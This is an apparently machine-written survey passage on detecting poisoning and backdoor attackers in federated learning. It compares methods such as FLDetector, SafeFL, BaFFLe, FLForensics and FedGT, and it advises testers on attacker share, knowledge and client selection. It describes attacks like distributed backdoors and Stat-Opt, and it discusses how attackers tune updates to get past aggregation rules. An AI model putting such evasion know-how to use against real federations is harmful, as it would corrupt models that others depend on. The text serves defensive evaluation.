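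The server looks for one kind of client at a time, in a fixed order, and sets aside the clients it finds before going on:

1. It compares each short history with the median short history. Clients whose history points more than 90 degrees away from the median have probably reversed the signs of their gradients.
2. It clusters the remaining short histories with DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. The smaller group should contain attackers who add random noise and honest clients with poor data, such as blurred photographs. The server sorts this group by distance from the median of the larger one, finds the widest gap, and flags the clients beyond it.
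3. It splits the long histories into two groups with $k$-means and flags the smaller group as targeted attackers, for example clients that relabel every 1 as a 7.
4. It looks for a gap in the angles of the remaining short histories to identify the clients with poor data. The server keeps these clients but halves their weight in the average.

MUD-HoG's third step flags honest clients whenever there are no targeted attackers, as did the early detectors that split the clients in two and removed the smaller group. MUD-HoG finalizes a verdict only after flagging a client in two consecutive rounds, but this offers little protection because a long sum barely changes from one round to the next. FLDetector avoids the problem by checking for a second group before splitting the clients. The detection ratio reported for MUD-HoG would not reveal wrongly flagged clients because it counts only the clients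 the method was meant to find.

MUD-HoG assumes that attackers are a minority and attack in every round. Its designers did not test it against backdoors, and they concede that it may miss stealthy targeted attacks.

### Losses that clients report themselves

The cheapest kind of history is one number per client and round. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have every client report its average training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The server computes the relative change since the previous round,

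$$c_i^t = \frac{\lvert \ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1} \rvert}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon},$$

where $\ell_i^t$ is the reported loss and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A change above an upper threshold counts as a sign of poisoning. A change below a lower threshold is suspicious only while the loss is still high, when it suggests that the client is not really training.

A flagged client stays in the federation with a reduced weight. The server sets a counter for it, lowers the counter by one in each round without a new anomaly, and restores the full weight when the counter reaches zero. An attacker therefore cannot regain its influence by behaving well for a single round, and an honest client eventually regains its weight after a false alarm.

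This method is weak because its detection score does not depend on the update. A client can send an update of −10 and report losses of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72, which the server cannot check. The method can catch only attackers who report strange losses, as the attacker in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues did.

### What history costs, and when there is none

With 100 clients, FLDetector's server stores about 120 vectors, each as long as the model. The curvature estimate needs ten past changes in the global model and ten in the aggregated update, and the prediction formula needs every client's previous update. Zhang and colleagues count only the storage for the curvature estimate, which grows with the number of rounds in the window and the size of the model. MUD-HoG stores the last three gradients and the running sum for each client, so it needs 400 vectors for 100 clients, however many rounds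 the training lasts.

For ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in these experiments, one vector takes about 1 megabyte, so storage is not a problem. For a model with a billion weights, each vector takes 4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. FLDetector would then need about 480 gigabytes for 100 clients, and MUD-HoG 1.6 terabytes. Loss monitoring needs only each client's last loss and counter.

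Rare participation is a harder problem than storage. Suppose the server selects 50 of 10,000 clients in each of 1,000 rounds. Each client then joins five times on average, about 200 rounds apart. FLDetector's formula requires the client's update from the previous round, but the chance that a selected client also took part in that round is 0.5%, so in most rounds the server could not predict any client's update.

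The server could start from the client's last available update instead, but it would have to extrapolate over 200 rounds with a curvature estimate based on the last ten. A client that joins only five times would still never fill a ten-round window. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in their experiments by having all clients join every round.

The other two methods fail in different ways. MUD-HoG's short history would average three gradients computed on very different global models. Its long history is a sum, so it would be larger for a client that has joined eight times than for one that has joined twice, and $k$-means might separate the clients on that basis alone. Loss monitoring would flag honest clients because the global model had improved since they last joined. If a client's loss was 2.0 when it last joined and is 0.5 now, the 75% change looks like a sudden jump. Bhaskar and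 colleagues describe their setting as cross-device, but their formula needs losses from consecutive rounds.

Detectors that use a client's history also work only if the server can recognize that client over time. Otherwise, an attacker the server has removed can return as a new client with a clean record.

### Testing clients' models on synthetic data

If the server can test a client's current model, it doesn't need the client's history. FLTrust, described above, relies on a small clean data set for its reference. SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, creates a substitute data set on the server from the early global models.

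In the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages only the largest cluster and saves each resulting global model. It then starts with 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them moves the model as the real data did. In each step, the server picks a saved model $w^\alpha$, trains it on the artificial examples for $\Delta = 15$ steps to get $\hat w$, and changes the examples so as to reduce

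$$\lVert \hat w - w^{\alpha+\Delta} \rVert^2 ,$$

the squared distance to the global model saved 15 rounds later. Both the inputs and the labels of the examples change. The server repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times, depending on the data set, which means at least 75,000 training steps. It does so only once. In every round it then computes each client's loss on the 100 examples, which for 100 clients takes 10,000 predictions.

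SafeFL has two variants, which differ in how they use the losses to decide which clients to flag. SafeFL-ML flags every client whose loss is above the median, which is half the clients in every round, and weights the others in inverse proportion to their loss. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it flags at least 20 of the 70 honest ones even if it catches every attacker, so its FPR is at least about 29%. It still flags half the clients when nobody attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% detection accuracy that the paper reports for CIFAR-10 without an attack.

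Implementing the published formula for the client weights as written would also shrink the global model's parameters. The formula divides each client's inverse loss by the sum of inverse losses over all clients, including the flagged ones. If four clients have losses of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the last two are flagged, the other two get a weight of one third each. These weights add up to only two thirds, and because SafeFL-ML averages complete models, every parameter of the global model would shrink by a third. A working version presumably divides by the sum over the remaining clients.

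SafeFL-CL clusters the losses with mean-shift, which doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and keeps the models in the largest cluster. If all the losses are close together, it can accept every model. Both SafeFL variants exclude a flagged model only from the current round, because an attacker may pause its attack and an honest client may be flagged by chance. FLDetector instead removes flagged clients permanently.

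SafeFL needs no record of individual clients, so it can judge one it has never seen. But it depends on the first rounds, because attackers who pass the initial clustering help to shape the examples that the server uses to judge them for the rest of training. There is also no reason for the examples to contain a backdoor's trigger, so a backdoored model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs could have an ordinary loss on them. A tester should therefore try backdoors that change the model as little as possible.

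### Asking other clients to test the global model

The clients hold far more varied data than the server could make. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses the clients' data to test each new global model before the server adopts it. In every round, the server chooses some clients at random as validators. Each validator runs the new model on its own data and compares the errors in each class with those of recent global models. It votes to reject the new model if the errors have changed more than it would expect from the recent models. If enough validators vote to reject, the server discards the round's combined update and keeps the old model.

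The method assumes that a backdoor also changes the model's predictions on some ordinary inputs, usually in one or a few classes. These changes can have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose the recent models misclassified about 10% of a validator's car pictures and the new one misclassifies 19%. If cars are one of ten equally common classes and nothing else has changed, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points. An attacker could train the backdoor to leave such errors unchanged on its own data, but it doesn't know what data the validators hold.

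Malicious validators can vote to reject a clean model or to approve a backdoored one, so the number of votes needed for rejection matters. Suppose at most three of ten validators are malicious. If three votes were enough to reject a model, the attackers could block every clean round. If the server requires four votes and three malicious validators always approve, four of the seven honest ones must notice a backdoored model to reject it.

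BaFFLe does not identify which clients are malicious, so it is not a detector in the sense used here. Its false positives are clean rounds that it discards. Andreina and colleagues report detection rates of up to 100% and a false positive rate below 5% on photographs and handwritten characters, even though no validator had examples of the backdoor.

Since the server never learns who sent the bad update, it cannot exclude that client from later rounds, so attackers can stall training. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, about 40% of rounds include at least one attacker, and if 10% are malicious, almost every round does. If BaFFLe detected every attack, the server would discard all those rounds, including the honest clients' updates.

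BaFFLe needs no history of individual clients, but the validators must have the recent global models and spend time running them. It also needs a reasonably mature model to start from, because the global model changes too quickly early in training for the comparison to work. Andreina and colleagues argue, however, that backdoors planted that early disappear within a round.

### Tracing attackers after training

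If detectors miss a poisoned model, someone may eventually notice a suspicious mistake, such as a marked green car classified as a bird. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* presents FLForensics, a method that uses this one misclassified input to work out which clients caused the mistake.

During training, the server saves the global model and all the clients' updates at regular check points, by default in every tenth round. Let $x$ be the misclassified input, $y$ the wrong label and $\ell(x, y; w_t)$ the loss of the global model when $y$ is treated as the right answer. The influence score of client $i$ is

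$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot \Delta_i^t ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and the sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. An update that points against the gradient $\nabla \ell$ makes the wrong answer more likely and raises the client's score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the learning rate 1, an update of (−0.3, 0.1) adds 0.7 to the score, while an update of (0.1, 0.2) adds nothing.

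An honest client can also get a high score. If it has many pictures of birds, it pushes the model towards answering "bird" for almost any input, including the marked car. The server therefore calculates a second score, $s'_i$, with the same label but an unrelated input, which may be random noise. Honest clients with many bird pictures score high on both inputs, attackers score high only on the marked car, and most other clients score high on neither.

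The server clusters the clients by their two scores and treats every cluster with a positive average $s_i$ as suspect. It computes the ratio of the total $s'_i$ to the total $s_i$ for each suspect cluster and for all of them together, then flags the clusters whose ratio is no higher than the overall one. Suppose 20 attackers each score 4 on the car and 1 on the noise, and 10 bird lovers each score 3 and 6. The ratio is 0.25 for the attackers and 2 for the bird lovers, and the overall ratio is 80/110, or 0.73, so the server flags only the attackers.

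The overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster always falls at or below it. FLForensics therefore flags at least one client whenever there is a suspect cluster, even if no attack caused the model's error. In one experiment where the backdoor's trigger was too small to work, FLForensics flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers.

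The paper proposes first checking whether the two scores are similar in every suspect cluster. If they are, the server treats the input as an ordinary mistake. This check is the server's only protection against accusing honest clients over such mistakes. It correctly classified 48 of 50 backdoor inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

FLForensics needs much more storage than the other methods. For ResNet-20 with 100 clients and 150 check points, the server stored 15.22 gigabytes, or about 15,000 vectors. The same number of vectors for a model with a billion weights would take about 60 terabytes. Using fewer check points saves space but makes the method somewhat less accurate. With 10 instead of 150, the FPR rose from zero to 3.8%. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

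FLForensics adds up each client's influence over all the saved rounds in which the client took part. Those rounds need not be consecutive, so FLForensics tolerates irregular participation better than FLDetector. It still found every attacker when the server selected only 10% of the clients per round, but the server in that experiment saved all 1,500 rounds, so each client appeared in about 150 of them. A phone that joins only once or twice has little influence to add up, and the server may not have saved those rounds.

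The method works only for targeted attacks, including backdoors. An untargeted attack affects the second input too, so that input no longer separates attackers from honest clients. The method also cannot prevent harm, since it starts only after a model in use has made a mistake. But it can help repair the damage. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 17.4% to 5.6% after the server removed the flagged clients and trained again.

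### What secure aggregation hides and group testing recovers

Updates can reveal a client's training data, so many federations use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.1, 0.2 and −10. A and B agree on 7, A and C on −4, and B and C on 12, and the first client of each pair adds the number. The server receives:

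- from A: 0.1 + 7 − 4 = 3.1
- from B: 0.2 − 7 + 12 = 5.2
- from C: −10 + 4 − 12 = −18

The sum is −9.7, the same as the sum of the true updates, because every secret number appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The individual values are meaningless to the server. (Real protocols choose the numbers so that each masked value looks completely random, and they also have to cope with clients that drop out.)

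This protects attackers as well as honest clients. The server can tell that the sum is unusual, but not that C caused it. FLDetector, MUD-HoG, SafeFL, FLForensics and the detectors that compare clients within one round all need individual updates or models, so they cannot run in this setting. BaFFLe can, since it examines only the global model. The server could still compute the scores used in loss monitoring, but it cannot reduce the weight of an update that it cannot separate from the sum. Bhaskar and colleagues leave the combination with secure aggregation to future work.

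*FedGT* (2023) recovers some of the lost information through group testing, the idea behind pooling blood samples to find a small number of infected people with fewer tests. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group. It then checks each group's aggregate for signs of poisoning and uses the pattern of results to infer which clients are malicious.

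For example, suppose nine clients are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and each row and each column is a group, making six groups of three. If only the second row and the third column look poisoned, the attacker must be the client where they cross. The server has identified the attacker with six tests and has seen only sums of three updates. It cannot solve for the individual updates, because the six sums give only five independent equations for nine unknowns.

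If two attackers are in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns test as poisoned. These cross at four clients, and the server can't tell which two are malicious without testing more groups. The example also assumes that the tests are always correct and that each client sends the same update to both of its groups. A malicious client could send a clean update to one group and a poisoned one to the other unless the protocol prevents it.

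Group size trades off privacy against detection. Groups of one are ordinary federated learning, in which the server sees each client's update, and a single group of all clients is full secure aggregation. Larger groups hide each client better but dilute a malicious update among more honest ones, which makes the group's test less reliable. *FedGT* reports identifying malicious clients in cross-silo experiments with data poisoning, on digits, small photographs and medical images. A tester has to evaluate the group test and the decoding separately, because an attacker who can make a group's aggregate look clean never reaches the decoding step.

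### Scores, assumptions and storage

| Method | What it measures | Assumption to attack | What it must store or compute | Under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | Error in predicting a client's next update | Attackers are inconsistent over time | Every client's last update and ten rounds of global changes | Does not work |
| MUD-HoG | Average of recent gradients and sum of all gradients | Attackers are a minority and attack in every round | Four vectors per client | Does not work |
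| Loss monitoring | Change in the loss a client reports | An attacker's reported losses look abnormal | Last loss and a counter per client | Scores only |
| SafeFL | Loss of a client's model on synthetic data | Malicious models have unusual losses | Early global models, then 100 examples | Does not work |
| BaFFLe | Change in the global model's errors by class | A backdoor disturbs ordinary inputs too | Recent global models and validation by clients | Works, but names no client |
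| FLForensics | Influence on one misclassified input | Attackers affect that input more than an unrelated one | All updates from the saved rounds | Does not work |
| FedGT | Signs of poisoning in group aggregates | A malicious client visibly changes its groups' aggregates | Several group aggregations and a decoding step | Works within groups |

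## Setting the attacker and the federation for a test

Conditions unrelated to a detector's design can determine how well it scores. Khan and colleagues ran FLDetector on three image data sets, with small disturbances to the pictures or labels. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. On FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, it flagged no clients at all, so it missed every malicious one. A tester therefore has to choose the attacker and the federation deliberately, and state both, before running any attack.

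### The attacker's goal and access

Some detectors handle only one kind of attack. FLForensics, for instance, works only on targeted attacks. The tester has to choose between an attacker who tries to lower overall accuracy and one who tries to plant a backdoor, or test both.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider untargeted attacks highly relevant to federations in production, because these attacks affect every user and small ones may go unnoticed. If honest training would have produced a model with 85% accuracy and an attack holds it at 80%, the operator has no benchmark for comparison and will assume 80% is the best achievable result.

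The description of a backdoor attack needs to include the trigger, the label the attacker wants and the inputs that should receive it. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares backdoor attacks and defences under common settings. It notes that most studies use attacks that try to move inputs of every class into one target class, while the original tests of the Neurotoxin attack moved inputs of a single class into another. Success rates on these two tasks can't be compared with each other.

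The attacker's access to the clients matters as much as its goal. Shejwalkar and colleagues combine three choices: data or model poisoning, whether the attacker sees the global model, and whether it poisons once before training or adapts as training goes on. Of the eight combinations, they consider two practical:

- The attacker cannot see the model and poisons the clients' data once, before training.
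- The attacker breaks into devices, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of them, and rewrites their updates round by round.

They exclude the others because an attacker who has broken into a device can see the model and would prefer model poisoning, which is the stronger method. An attacker who cannot see the model has nothing to adapt new poisoned data to. This reasoning fits phones better than hospitals. A hospital employee in a cross-silo federation might be able to edit patient records and see each global model but not change the training program, which is one of the excluded combinations.

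Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning because the honest training program limits the updates it can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that contains the function max(x, y). The function's gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no training data can make it 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update.

However, a data poisoner can gain influence by using more data. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow up to 100 times as much poisoned data as an average client holds. Under the weighted average of McMahan and colleagues, a client with that much data would have 100/149, or 67%, of the weight in a round of 50 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found in their experiments that capping the data each client could contribute was highly effective against data poisoning without any detector. Dao and colleagues found that some studies weight clients by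 their data and others weight them equally, so a tester also has to state which average the server uses.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the detector, the other clients' updates, both or neither. These two kinds of knowledge differ greatly in how hard they are to obtain, but many papers combine them by calling the attacker strong or weak.

An attacker can easily learn which detector a federation uses. Many detectors are published with their code, and a single employee can reveal which one a company uses. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for realistic attackers, but in both of their practical cases they still assume that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule, and they tune their attacks to get past it. Khan and colleagues make the same assumption. Dao and colleagues do not, so their results show how defences perform against attackers who don't take them into account.

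It is much harder for an attacker to know what honest clients are sending in the current round. Khan and colleagues assume by default that the attacker has this knowledge, but use a weaker attacker without it in some tests. Chen and colleagues object that a malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest client before starting to compute its own update, and might then miss the server's deadline. In their simulations, malicious clients share information only with one another.

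A middle position is to let the malicious clients train honestly on their own clean data and use the results as a sample of what other clients will send. They can also work out the previous round's average from the change in the global model, as described earlier, provided that they received the model in both rounds. Every member of a cross-silo federation does, but an attacker in a cross-device federation receives the model only in rounds when the server selects one of its clients.

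### How many clients the attacker controls

Research on untargeted attacks usually assumes that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum for cross-device federations at 0.1% if the attacker poisons data and 0.01% if the attacker has to break into devices. They based these limits on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of compromised clients. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs a cross-device federation for Gboard, so they knew such systems well but also had an interest in showing them to be safe.

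Their main argument is that controlling a large share of clients would cost too much. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They estimate roughly $25 a phone, which comes to over $6 billion, compared with $2.5 million for 0.01% of clients. The attacker could rent or build a network of hijacked phones instead, but would have to hide it from security software and pay engineers to keep up with every change in the app. Anyone with such a network could also use it more directly, such as by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider might reach a share above 10%, but would probably control the server as well, which would make a detector on that server useless.

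The argument assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients. If an attacker can register thousands of clients without owning any phones, each client costs far less and the limits no longer hold. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

They measured what attackers within these limits achieve against plain averaging:

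| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, but their results for model poisoning are less reassuring. Accuracy on FEMNIST falls by ten points, and they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a system in production. When the server selects 50 clients per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of all clients is selected in only about one round in 200. But plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so a few malicious updates can be enough to damage the model.

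Defences that need little computation close most of this gap. One is norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit. With robust rules of this kind, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of the clients were malicious. These results cover only untargeted attacks, not backdoors.

Such small percentages are also hard to simulate. A test needs at least 10,000 clients before 0.01% amounts to one attacker. They don't apply to a cross-silo federation, where one malicious hospital among ten is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in their cross-silo experiments. They consider model poisoning unlikely there, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But contracts don't bind an outsider who breaks into a hospital's computers, so a cautious tester includes at least one malicious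 member, whatever the percentage.

### How often the server selects them

In a cross-device federation, an attacker can act only in rounds when the server selects one of its clients. Many studies leave out this limit. Among these studies, Dao and colleagues found attackers that join one round with greatly enlarged updates, attackers that join at fixed intervals, and groups of attackers that all join every round for a while.

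These differences can reverse the ranking of defences. Dao and colleagues planted a backdoor with a fixed trigger in a CIFAR-10 model, with 10% of the clients malicious. When the server selected clients at random over 300 rounds, the ASR was 5% under Krum and 83% under the trimmed mean. When all the attackers joined a single round and scaled up their updates, the ASR was 76% under Krum and 1% under the trimmed mean. The scaled updates lay close to one another, so Krum treated them as the honest group. The trimmed mean dropped their extreme values but could not filter out the small changes of the longer attack.

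The strength of the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious client plants a different piece of the trigger, depends on how clients are selected for each round. Its designers found it stronger than an ordinary backdoor, but in their tests all the attackers took part together at fixed intervals. With random selection and plain averaging, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 38% for DBA and 58% for a fixed trigger of the same size on CIFAR-10, and 0.2% and 65% on FEMNIST. When they selected clients in a way similar to the original tests, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

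Chen and colleagues calculate how many malicious clients some of these assumptions require. In their example, a federation has 100 clients, the server selects 10 at random for each round, and the attacker wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability. They conclude that the attacker must control at least 71 clients. This is correct if the server can draw the same client more than once in a round, since the probability is then 98.9% with 70 malicious clients and 99.1% with 71.

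A real server selects ten different clients. If $K$ of the 100 are malicious and $X$ is the number of malicious clients in the round, the probability is

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{100-K}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} .$$

This gives 98.9% for $K = 68$ and 99.1% for $K = 69$, so 69 clients are enough. Even with this small correction, a study that places four attackers in every round of ten has in effect given the attacker more than two thirds of the federation. That is far more than most detectors can tolerate, since they need an honest majority.

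However, the calculation does not mean that an attack needs four malicious clients per round. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, at least four of them appear in only 0.8% of rounds, but at least one appears in 67%. Dao and colleagues used these client counts on CIFAR-10, and the fixed trigger still reached an ASR of 58% under plain averaging.

In a second example, Chen and colleagues assume that the server selects 10% of clients per round and calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five rounds. This is the chance that the server selects one particular client in all five given rounds. A group of attackers needs only one member selected in each round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the probability of this in five given rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%.

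The tester also has to decide when the attack starts. Dao and colleagues followed earlier studies and attacked only after the global model had converged, which on CIFAR-10 meant after 2,000 rounds without attackers. A detector that uses data from past rounds may behave differently if the attackers are present from the beginning. For example, when a client reverses its gradients, FLDetector's error for that client is large only in the round when the reversal begins.

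### Which data, and how to divide it

Researchers make most choices about the federation for convenience, and many of these choices favour the defence. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and recorded the data set, the division of the data, the training algorithm, the type of federation, the attacks and the evaluation in each. About half the papers used IID data, about 40% trained with FedSGD, and only 24% tested a cross-device federation. MNIST was the most common data set, at about 30%, followed by FEMNIST at 20%. (Khan and colleagues say in one place, but not in another, that these 30% used only MNIST.) All the popular data sets contained images. The papers came from leading venues, so the counts may not hold for the rest of the literature.

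To measure how much the choice of data set matters, Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean on several data sets, with 20% malicious clients. Their attack, Stat-Opt, pushes the average update backwards as far as the aggregation rule allows. Under FedAvg, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST, so a test on MNIST alone would have made the trimmed mean look like an almost perfect defence, but accuracy fell by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

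Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST's simplicity. The digits are easy to learn and honest updates lie close together, so a malicious update cannot differ much from them without standing out. Another possible explanation is that the trimmed mean works better on MNIST. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by running the same attack under plain averaging. If the attack barely harms the model even without a defence, the tester cannot use the data set to judge whether the defence works.

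How the data is divided among clients can matter as much as which data set is used. Researchers who start from a single data set such as CIFAR-10 have to create non-IID clients artificially, and Khan and colleagues compared the two most popular ways to do this.

The FCJ split puts the clients into as many groups as there are classes. With ten classes and a bias of 0.5, the "cat" group receives half of all the cat pictures, and each of the other nine groups receives one eighteenth of them. The simulation then divides each group's pictures at random among its members. With 100 clients, every client therefore has about nine others with the same mixture, and all clients have about the same amount of data. This means the simulation can't test how a detector treats a client with a unique mixture, such as the only children's hospital in a federation.

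The other method divides each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter $\alpha$ sets how unequal the shares are. When $\alpha$ is large, all clients receive similar mixtures of classes, and when it is small, a client may receive most of one class and none of another. The clients also end up with different amounts of data. Khan and colleagues compared data sets split by both methods with natural ones and found that the Dirichlet split resembled the natural ones more closely.

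They then tested the trimmed mean on FashionMNIST with the most uneven setting of each method:

| Split | No attack | Stat-Opt attack |
|---|---|---|
| FCJ, bias 0.9 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 86% | 59% |

Without an attack, accuracy is slightly higher on the Dirichlet split than on FCJ. Under attack, it falls by 27 points on the Dirichlet split but only 9 on FCJ. Accuracy without an attack is therefore a poor guide to how hard a split is for a defence. Dyn-Opt, a stronger attack that also adapts its direction to the data, reduced accuracy on the Dirichlet split to 51%.

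The term "non-IID" is too vague to describe a test on its own. Dao and colleagues found values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.9 in the backdoor literature and used 0.5. A tester should report the method and its parameter, try more than one value, and include a data set with natural clients, such as FEMNIST, where each client is one writer.

### Training algorithm and scale

FedSGD gives an attacker more rounds to act in than FedAvg, because it needs many more to train the same model. An earlier study of FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and the Stat-Opt attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues switched to FedAvg and tuned its settings. Their model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced this only to 96%. A paper that uses FedSGD may therefore report a damaging attack and a large recovery when a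 better training algorithm would have prevented most of the damage.

FedAvg's extra training steps weaken FLDetector's predictions, so using FedAvg does not necessarily make detection easier. Fast training can also finish before the detector starts. Zhang and colleagues start FLDetector in round 50, but Khan and colleagues had finished training on MNIST by then. A tester should use the algorithm that the federation will run, usually FedAvg, and check that the detector starts early enough to be useful.

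Khan and colleagues ran a larger test on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with about 340,000 users as clients. The server selected 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds and used no defence beyond averaging. Stat-Opt did significant damage with 20% malicious clients, but that share amounts to more than 60,000 devices. The damage disappeared at lower shares, with the limit given as 5% in one passage and 2% in another.

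Two per cent is 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues used to lower accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, also without a defence. The federations differ in data, model and attack. The server's optimiser, Adam, may also have helped protect the Stack Overflow federation, because it rescales each step and so limits the effect of one enormous update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr co-wrote both papers, so the results are not independent checks of each other. Together they suggest that there is no single percentage at which an undefended federation becomes unsafe.

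### Deployment risk and the limits of a method

Researchers disagree about how strong the attacker in a test should be. Shejwalkar et al. and Chen et al. argue that tests with idealised attackers overstate the danger. Others argue that a defence must be tested against the strongest attacker its designers can build, because real attackers will not limit themselves to the behaviour seen in published experiments.

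Chen and colleagues support their view with simulations in their own software, TFLlib. They ran up to six published backdoor attacks on each of six data sets, which covered images, text and tables. The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round, between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and no defence was active. In the ideal setting, most data sets were IID and all clients had equally good devices and connections. In the practical setting, the clients differed in their data, devices and connections.

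In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many data sets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, only a backdoor for rare inputs stayed consistently effective, while three other attacks had much lower success rates. On shopping records, DBA worked well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still reached high success rates on CIFAR-10 and both text data sets. Adding attackers did not always make an attack stronger.

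The experiment shows that the setting matters, but not which part of it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to random selection, yet the two settings, as they define them, differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections. They also left out their results for untargeted attacks, which they considered incomplete. Because no defence was active, the experiment can help an operator decide whether it needs a detector, but not whether a particular detector works.

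The measurements of Dao and colleagues partly support both sides. DBA lost much of its strength under random selection, as the realists would expect, but attacks that optimise their trigger did not. With 10% malicious clients selected at random on CIFAR-10, A3FL reached an ASR of 97% and IBA reached 100% under plain averaging. Part of this success comes from the optimised triggers themselves rather than from poisoning. They exploit features that the honest model has learned, and they fooled it in up to 60% of cases before the attackers had sent any malicious updates. IBA makes each malicious client train a trigger generator until it works well enough, and Dao and colleagues warn that this could take too long in a real federation.

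The case for testing against the strongest attacker holds even if such attacks are rare. Designers of a general-use detector don't know who will attack it or with how many clients, so any limit they assume may be wrong for the next federation. The definition of an adaptive attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reflects this view. Khan and colleagues also recommend strong attacks tailored to the defence, but they ask for tests at realistic scale as well, and see no conflict between the two. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves explain the unrealistic numbers in earlier work mainly by its aim of analysing the worst case.

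The two camps are answering different questions. An operator wants to know how likely an attack is to harm its own federation, which depends on its clients, how it selects them and the attacker's resources. A researcher wants to know how strong an attacker must be before a method fails. A detector that fails when 20% of clients are malicious may still be adequate for a keyboard app. Success when 0.01% are malicious may not be evidence that the detector works if the model would have withstood the attack without it, as on Stack Overflow.

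A test with a low share of malicious clients can still show how many honest clients a detector removes for each attacker. Suppose that 0.1% of clients are malicious, the server selects 50 per round, and the detector has an FNR of zero and an FPR of 5%. On average, it flags one malicious client every 20 rounds and 2.5 honest clients every round, or about 50 honest clients for each attacker. If 20% of clients were malicious, the same detector, at the same error rates, would flag an average of 10 attackers and 2 honest clients per round.

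A tester should therefore run and report both kinds of test, with settings such as these:

| Choice | Test of deployment risk | Test of the method's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clients controlled | A share the attacker could afford, and at least one client | Rising shares, until the detector fails |
| Selection | As the server does it, usually at random | At random, then with attackers in every round |
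| Knowledge of the detector | Complete | Complete |
| Knowledge of honest updates | Only what malicious clients receive or can estimate | All updates of the round |
| Data | The federation's own, or a data set with natural clients | Several Dirichlet splits, including very uneven ones |
| Algorithm | The one in use | FedAvg, and any other that the detector's proof assumes |
| Comparison | Plain averaging under the same attack | Plain averaging under the same attack |

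The attacker knows the detector in both columns because that knowledge is very easy to get. A test with a realistic number of malicious clients should still include attackers who take the defence into account.

The results are most useful side by side. Suppose a detector first fails when 5% of clients are compromised, and the operator of a phone keyboard expects no more than 0.1%. An attacker would need 50 times the expected maximum number of phones, and the operator can judge whether its estimate could be that far off. A federation of ten hospitals has no such margin, because one compromised hospital is 10% of its members.

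## Running known attacks first

Off-the-shelf attacks are easy to run, and many have public code. Testers can use them to check whether a detector works at all, including against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. A failure is more informative than a success, because any attacker can download the same code and evade the detector, while a success shows only that the detector stops an attacker who doesn't take it into account.

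The tester should first run each attack without the detector to check that the attack works. Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector against a backdoor attack, using the coordinate-wise median as the aggregation rule. On MNIST, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.5% both with and without FLDetector, so the detector had nothing to prevent. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 91% without FLDetector and 2% with it. Only the CIFAR-10 result is evidence that the detector helps.

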